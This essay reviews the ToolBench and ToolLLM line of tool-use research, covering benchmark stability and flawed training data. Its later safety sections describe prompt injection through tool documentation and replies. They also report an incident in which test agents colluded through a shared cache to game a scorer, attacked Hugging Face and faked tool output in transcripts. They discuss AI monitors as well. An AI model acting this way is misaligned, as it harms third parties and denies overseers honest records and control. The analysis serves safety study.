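StableToolBench is more stable. When Guo and colleagues disabled half of the working tools, GPT-3.5's score with tree search only fell from 68.1 to 67.3. But the new judge, GPT-4 Turbo, is only somewhat better than GPT-3.5 at deciding whether an answer solved its task. It was right 74% of the time, compared with 68% for GPT-3.5, a difference of three questions out of 50. Accuracy in comparing two solutions improved much more, from 56% to 78%. GPT-4 also scored below GPT-3.5 with tree search, an odd reversal of the original order. Small gaps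 between models in the revised scores probably mean little.

The simulated APIs are another compromise. Human annotators couldn't reliably tell simulated replies from real ones, and a reviewer found 90% of a sample of 50 consistent with the documentation. But Guo and colleagues only wanted plausible replies, so a simulated weather service can return any reasonable temperature. They also told the simulator to give useful content even when the real examples were mostly errors. The simulated tools are therefore probably more helpful than the real ones, so the benchmark is a weaker test of how well models cope with tool failures.

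*SEAL* (2024) also found ToolBench highly unstable, and criticised simulators for adding random variation of their own. *ToLeaP* (2025), an attempt to reproduce many tool benchmarks, reported that StableToolBench's code supported only LLaMA-2 and earlier models. A successor, *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI* (2025), found a significant gap between simulated and real replies, and trained specialised models to imitate more than 7,000 real APIs.

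### Faults in the training data

Repairing the test doesn't change the training data. In *ToolGrad*, Zhou, Uehara and colleagues (2025) criticise ToolBench for writing each instruction before anyone knows whether the tools can carry it out. Some test instructions turned out to be impossible with the tools supplied. In StableToolBench, 335 of the 1,100 tasks failed the vote, which gives a rough estimate of how many were impossible, though the voting models also make mistakes.

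They also found bad steps, such as calls to the wrong tool, inside solutions that ToolBench counts as successful. If ChatGPT makes a useless call and then recovers without giving up, DFSDT keeps the call in the solution, and ToolLLaMA learns to copy it.

ToolGrad reverses the order by first building a chain of API calls that work, then having a language model write an instruction to match. This succeeded 99.8% of the time, compared with 63.8% for DFSDT. Zhou and colleagues trained Google's Gemma 3 models on 500 such examples and compared them with the same models trained on ToolBench. They used ToolBench's hardest test group and their own scoring scale. At 12 billion parameters, the ToolGrad model scored 19.6 and the best ToolBench version scored 18.1. At four billion, both scored 17.6, and at one billion, ToolGrad scored 14.1 and ToolBench 3.3.

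Surprisingly, 500 ToolGrad examples matched ToolBench on its own test. But the models also differed in method, since the ToolGrad models wrote all their calls at once while the ToolBench models worked step by step. As the team added more ToolGrad examples, performance on BFCL, the tool-calling benchmark, rose and then fell. The experiment also complicates the case for tree search, because the two larger ToolBench-trained models did worse with it than with ReAct. The 12-billion-parameter model scored 18.1 with ReAct and 12.3 with tree search.

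### ToolBench in 2026

Researchers still use ToolBench, often in its revised form. *ToolOmni* (2026) keeps the original three levels of novelty and reports solvable pass rates with GPT-5 Mini as the judge. *Robust and Efficient Tool Orchestration via Layered Execution Structures with Reflective Correction* (2026) uses the 765 solvable tasks and includes ToolLLaMA among its models. *ToolGate* (2026) reports the older pass and win rates alongside results on MCP-Universe, a newer benchmark. Because papers use so many different judges and versions of ToolBench, readers can't safely compare scores across them.

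The training recipe is now used mainly as a baseline. *ParaTool* (Yu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) applied it to two newer open models, using new solutions from GPT-4o. On StableToolBench, the retrained Llama 3.1 8B had a pass rate of 65.4% and the retrained Qwen2.5 7B had 68.3%, roughly nine or ten points higher than the same models given only the tools' documentation. But putting worked examples in the prompt, with no fine-tuning, did about as well, at 65.7% and 67.0%.

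The recipe lowered Llama's average on BFCL's synthetic tasks from 89.6% with documentation alone to 72.5%. Accuracy also dropped on tasks that required no choice between tools, so retrieval mistakes can't be the only cause. Yu and colleagues attribute the fall to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites older abilities. Their own method, which trains a small separate set of parameters for each tool, scored higher on both benchmarks, but it can't use a new tool until someone trains parameters for that tool.

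Other competitors include reinforcement learning and two families of models fine-tuned for tool calls, ToolACE and Hammer. *TRACE* (2026), which trains agents on targeted capabilities, reports results on τ²-Bench, ToolSandbox and the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified.

Some newer benchmarks avoid ToolEval's main weakness by checking what the agent changed. *E-Bench* (2026) requires exact changes to a product's state and gives no partial credit. The best of 11 models, Kimi-K3, succeeded in 73.8% of attempts but completed only 58.8% of tasks on all three tries. StableToolBench removed the unreliability of tools, and *Beyond Function Calling* (2026) restores it by adding recoverable tool faults to solvable tasks. It finds that current agents often fail to notice these faults.

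Newer benchmarks can also be unreliable. For *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues had experts review 496 results from BFCL, τ²-Bench, LiveMCPBench and MCP-Atlas, and the experts disagreed with the official verdict on 92. LiveMCPBench, like ToolBench, uses a language model as judge, and 23 evaluations of one unchanged setup gave scores from 57.9% to 76.8%. Automated checks can also be faulty. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) reports that after the maintainers of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, repaired some of its tasks, the average pass rate on one programming task rose from 5% to 80%. On another, it fell from 53.3% to 36.7% because the broken version had been accepting wrong answers.

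## What does the work imply for AI systems that act on their own?

A chatbot with access to a booking system can spend its user's money on the wrong flight, as well as get a flight time wrong. "Tool Learning with Foundation Models" discusses such risks at some length. "ToolLLM" doesn't discuss safety at all, and the version that Qin and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in 2024 has no ethics section.

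### Tools that mislead the model

In the survey, Qin and colleagues point out that an attacker could target the tools instead of the model. The attacker might rewrite a tool's manual or tamper with the tool itself, for example by making a news API return biased reports. Most research on defenses at the time covered only the model. Qin and colleagues wanted models that could also check their tools and correct for faults in them.

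The weakness arises because a language model reads the user's request, the tool's documentation and the tool's replies as one stretch of text. If a web page or tool description contains an instruction to forward the user's emails, the model may mistake it for a real request and follow it. Security researchers call this prompt injection, and it is now a standard concern about agents that read web pages and email.

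ToolLLaMA is probably quite vulnerable to misleading API documentation, though ToolLLM doesn't test this. The model and the retriever both rely on the documentation, so whoever writes it has a lot of influence. A dishonest developer could write a description that matches many common requests, so that the retriever keeps selecting their API.

Qin and colleagues also hoped that tools would make AI systems more robust, because small changes in wording can alter a foundation model's answer but may not affect a tool built for one purpose. This holds for a calculator, which returns the same sum however the user phrased the question. The argument is much less convincing for a search engine, whose results contain text written by strangers. The model also still writes the request, so a misleading prompt can make it send the wrong numbers to a working calculator.

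"Tool Learning with Foundation Models" proposes, as one defence, that models notice when sources conflict and work out which to trust. In the paper's case studies, the March 2023 version of ChatGPT corrected a mistaken belief after reading a tool's reply and noticed when two sources disagreed. These results are encouraging, but a model that drops its own belief when a tool contradicts it will sometimes drop a correct one.

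The common interface that the survey calls for also creates a security risk, because a shared standard makes it easier to connect any tool, including a malicious one. Such a standard also guarantees little about quality. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) is close to what Qin and colleagues asked for, and the TOUCAN team had to discard most of the MCP servers it found.

### Which tools should a model have?

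Qin and colleagues asked whether models should be allowed to use every human tool. They considered calculators and translators safe, but thought that access to the internet or the power to make real-world decisions could be dangerous, because a model could spread falsehoods or even cause deaths. They wanted researchers and companies to deliberate before giving a model such a tool. For drones, robots and other physical tools, they suggested fail-safes and continuous monitoring of the model's actions.

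ToolLLM then went from the survey's 18 tools to thousands. Qin and colleagues describe a filter that tested whether each API worked well, but not whether it could do harm, so a working payment service would have passed despite its risks.

ToolLLM does not estimate how many of its APIs could change anything, though the team had the data for a first estimate. They recorded each API's HTTP method, the part of a web request that indicates the type of operation. By convention, GET requests only fetch data, while POST and DELETE requests can submit or remove it. The method is an imperfect guide, since many developers use POST for ordinary searches, but it would also have made a rough safety filter easy to build.

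The risk the survey raises about internet access now has a real example. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave agents internet access during a cybersecurity evaluation, to match the tools an attacker would have. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), agents in a small number of runs took sustained action against real people, which went beyond their task. AISI had granted too much access, despite having a good reason and more expertise than most organisations. It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, then tightened internet access and added real-time monitoring before resuming most of its work.

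### Should the model have been open?

Qin and colleagues published ToolLLM's code, data and trained model. They argued that keeping the best tool-using models closed limited who could use and improve the technology, and they called it urgent to give open models the same skills. They also wanted to understand how models learn to use tools, which the companies behind the closed models hadn't explained.

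Openness also let Guo and colleagues find the faults in ToolBench, and an open model can help with privacy. In the survey, Qin and colleagues note that a personal financial assistant needs to see income, expenses and investments, and that users must upload this data because large models usually run on cloud servers. A company can run a model of ToolLLaMA's size on its own machines, although any outside API it calls will still receive whatever the model sends.

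The main argument against open release is that once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't withdraw it or decide which tools they connect to it. OpenAI kept that control over ChatGPT Plugins. Qin and colleagues credit OpenAI with setting strict standards and starting with a few essential tools, but one of these was a web browser, the kind of access they call risky elsewhere in the survey.

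Restricting the model matters less if the services it calls can control access well themselves. A bank, for example, can require a password, limit spending and block suspicious transactions whether the model behind a request is open or closed. But if services can't tell an agent from a customer, the model's developer is one of the few parties able to prevent misuse.

The case for releasing ToolLLaMA seems strong. The model performed worse than GPT-3.5 in the revised tests, and anyone could already pay to use GPT-3.5, so the release probably added little to what a malicious user could do. This argument weakens as open models improve.

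### Actions that can't be undone

Two of ToolLLM's design choices become more troubling when a tool call can change something in the outside world. The paper discusses neither problem, but both follow from its methods.

DFSDT's backtracking is harmless if the abandoned calls only looked things up, but it doesn't undo calls that took actions. Suppose a user wants a flight and a hotel. The model books a flight, finds no hotel for those dates and gives up. The program goes back to the point before the booking and prompts the model for a different action, so the model books a flight on another date. This time it finds a hotel and the search ends in success, but the user has paid for two flights.

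ToolLLM's prompts could make this worse. After backtracking, ChatGPT reads that all its previous attempts failed, even though the first booking went through. It also sees only the actions it tried from the point it returned to. If it had emailed the user's colleagues later on the abandoned path, the email wouldn't be on the list, and the model could send a second one with different dates. The main prompt includes the warning that "state changes are irreversible", but the search method backtracks as if they could be undone.

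Repeated runs of ReAct would have the same problem, because each new run could make another booking. The harm during ToolLLM's data collection was probably small, since nearly all the API calls in the paper's examples fetch information or generate text.

For an agent with real accounts, the obvious remedy is to backtrack freely over calls that only read data and ask the user before making any other call. ToolLLM has no action for asking the user. The survey's framework includes user feedback at every step, and Qin and colleagues suggested that models ask about unclear requests. Another remedy is to search in a simulation and then run only the successful sequence for real. StableToolBench's simulated APIs show how this might work, but a simulated airline API can't provide current seat availability.

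The other design choice is how ToolEval compares solutions. One of its six criteria favours the solution that tried more potentially useful APIs. Another penalises repeated calls, but only when both solutions used the same number of APIs. Qin and colleagues chose these criteria because they found that some human experts liked solutions that checked information against several sources, though others preferred a quick answer from a few APIs.

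The second group has a better case when private data is involved. Each additional API may send the user's address or travel plans to another company, and each reply could contain a hidden instruction. None of the six criteria penalises side effects. The win rate wasn't used to train ToolLLaMA, so the criterion affected which methods looked good rather than what the model learned. The criterion would matter more if a developer used the same criteria as a training reward.

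### Assistants that don't wait to be asked

Qin and colleagues expected assistants to move from answering requests to acting on a user's behalf. They warned that such proactive systems could have unintended effects, and that one assistant's behaviour could set off a chain reaction among others. They recommended building in fail-safes.

Companies now sell assistants of this kind. *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* (Parvez, 2026) reports that both companies' agents can access emails, logins and calendar events. Muse can cancel subscriptions in the background and phone an insurance company to negotiate, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI，将迎战Meta Muse* (财联社, 2026). OpenAI's agents also work inside Slack and Microsoft Teams (Capelouto, *OpenAI unveils its Muse competitor*, 2026), so a mistake could also affect a user's colleagues.

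Meta says each Muse agent runs on its own secure computer. This should limit the damage if someone takes over one agent, but it doesn't help when an agent uses its legitimate access to cancel the wrong subscription.

Deciding how capable a model should be is also separate from deciding what it may access. TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched its agents less than a day after delaying a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns. The agents ran on the existing GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI gave much wider access to people's accounts. The survey's question about which tools to allow applies to that decision about access.

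### When the goal is all that counts

Qin and colleagues also warned that rewarding a model only for reaching a goal doesn't regulate how it gets there, a point they took from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and others. They thought this had caused no catastrophe so far because earlier models could do little. A model with tools can do much more, so they wanted it to follow rules for using them.

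ToolLLM's data shows how easy it is to overlook the way a model completes a task. The team kept any solution that succeeded, so an intrusive call could have entered the training data as easily as the useless calls that Zhou and colleagues found.

A much more serious case came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two staff members of METR, an independent AI evaluator, investigated the break-in with a contractor from Redwood Research and published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, summarised the findings under the same title.

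The agents were taking a hacking test, each in its own sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it. One agent concluded that it couldn't solve its task legitimately and turned a shared software cache into a message board. More than 50 agents posted on it within a few hours, and about 1,200 eventually used it to help each other cheat. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. In their written reasoning, they most often explained that they wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick or tamper with it.

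This incident closely fits two of the survey's warnings. The agents pursued a passing score by means nobody had approved, and one agent's workaround spread to hundreds of others. It also shows a weakness in approving tools one at a time. A software cache seems about as harmless as a calculator, and few people would have expected agents to communicate through it.

The break-in is weaker evidence about ordinary assistants. The test required the agents to exploit software, so they were already attacking things when they went too far. A shopping agent starts from a very different task. Greenblatt also says the investigation didn't assess OpenAI's safeguards, so it doesn't show how much of the blame lies with the models rather than poor security.

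ToolLLM let a model give up, and ToolEval gave credit for an honest refusal. StableToolBench removed the impossible tasks, which made the scores more stable, but the benchmark no longer tests whether a model stops when it should.

### Can people see what an agent is doing?

In "Tool Learning with Foundation Models", Qin and colleagues hoped that tools would make AI easier to understand. A foundation model's internal calculations are hard to read, but its tool calls leave a record. The researchers thought this record would let users see which tools a model had called and why, which would be especially valuable in medicine and finance.

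ToolLLM keeps such a record but isn't designed to show it to the user. According to ChatGPT's instructions for ending a task, the user will see only the final answer. In the double-booking example, the user wouldn't learn about the first flight until the bill arrived, unless the model mentioned it in that answer.

The Hugging Face investigation gives the hope some support, because investigators worked out what had happened from about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' reasoning. But Greenblatt reports that more than 7% of the transcripts contained false tool output, because agents had found a way to appear to run one command while running another. The investigators found no sign that agents had managed to alter the original transcripts, and the fakes that they saw were obvious tests. Still, developers can't assume that a log is accurate if the agent can influence what goes into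 it.

Checking tool calls has become a normal safety measure. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the typical arrangement, in which one AI model reviews another's actions and written reasoning and tries to stop it before it causes harm. The accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), reports that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than the institute's researchers expected. For example, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research, GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing out any working, maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the best earlier model.

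As written reasoning becomes less informative, the record of tool calls becomes more important, but it can't fully replace the reasoning. A reader can see from a log that an agent bought a second ticket, but may not be able to tell whether the agent misunderstood the request, followed an instruction hidden in a web page or backtracked after a failed hotel search.
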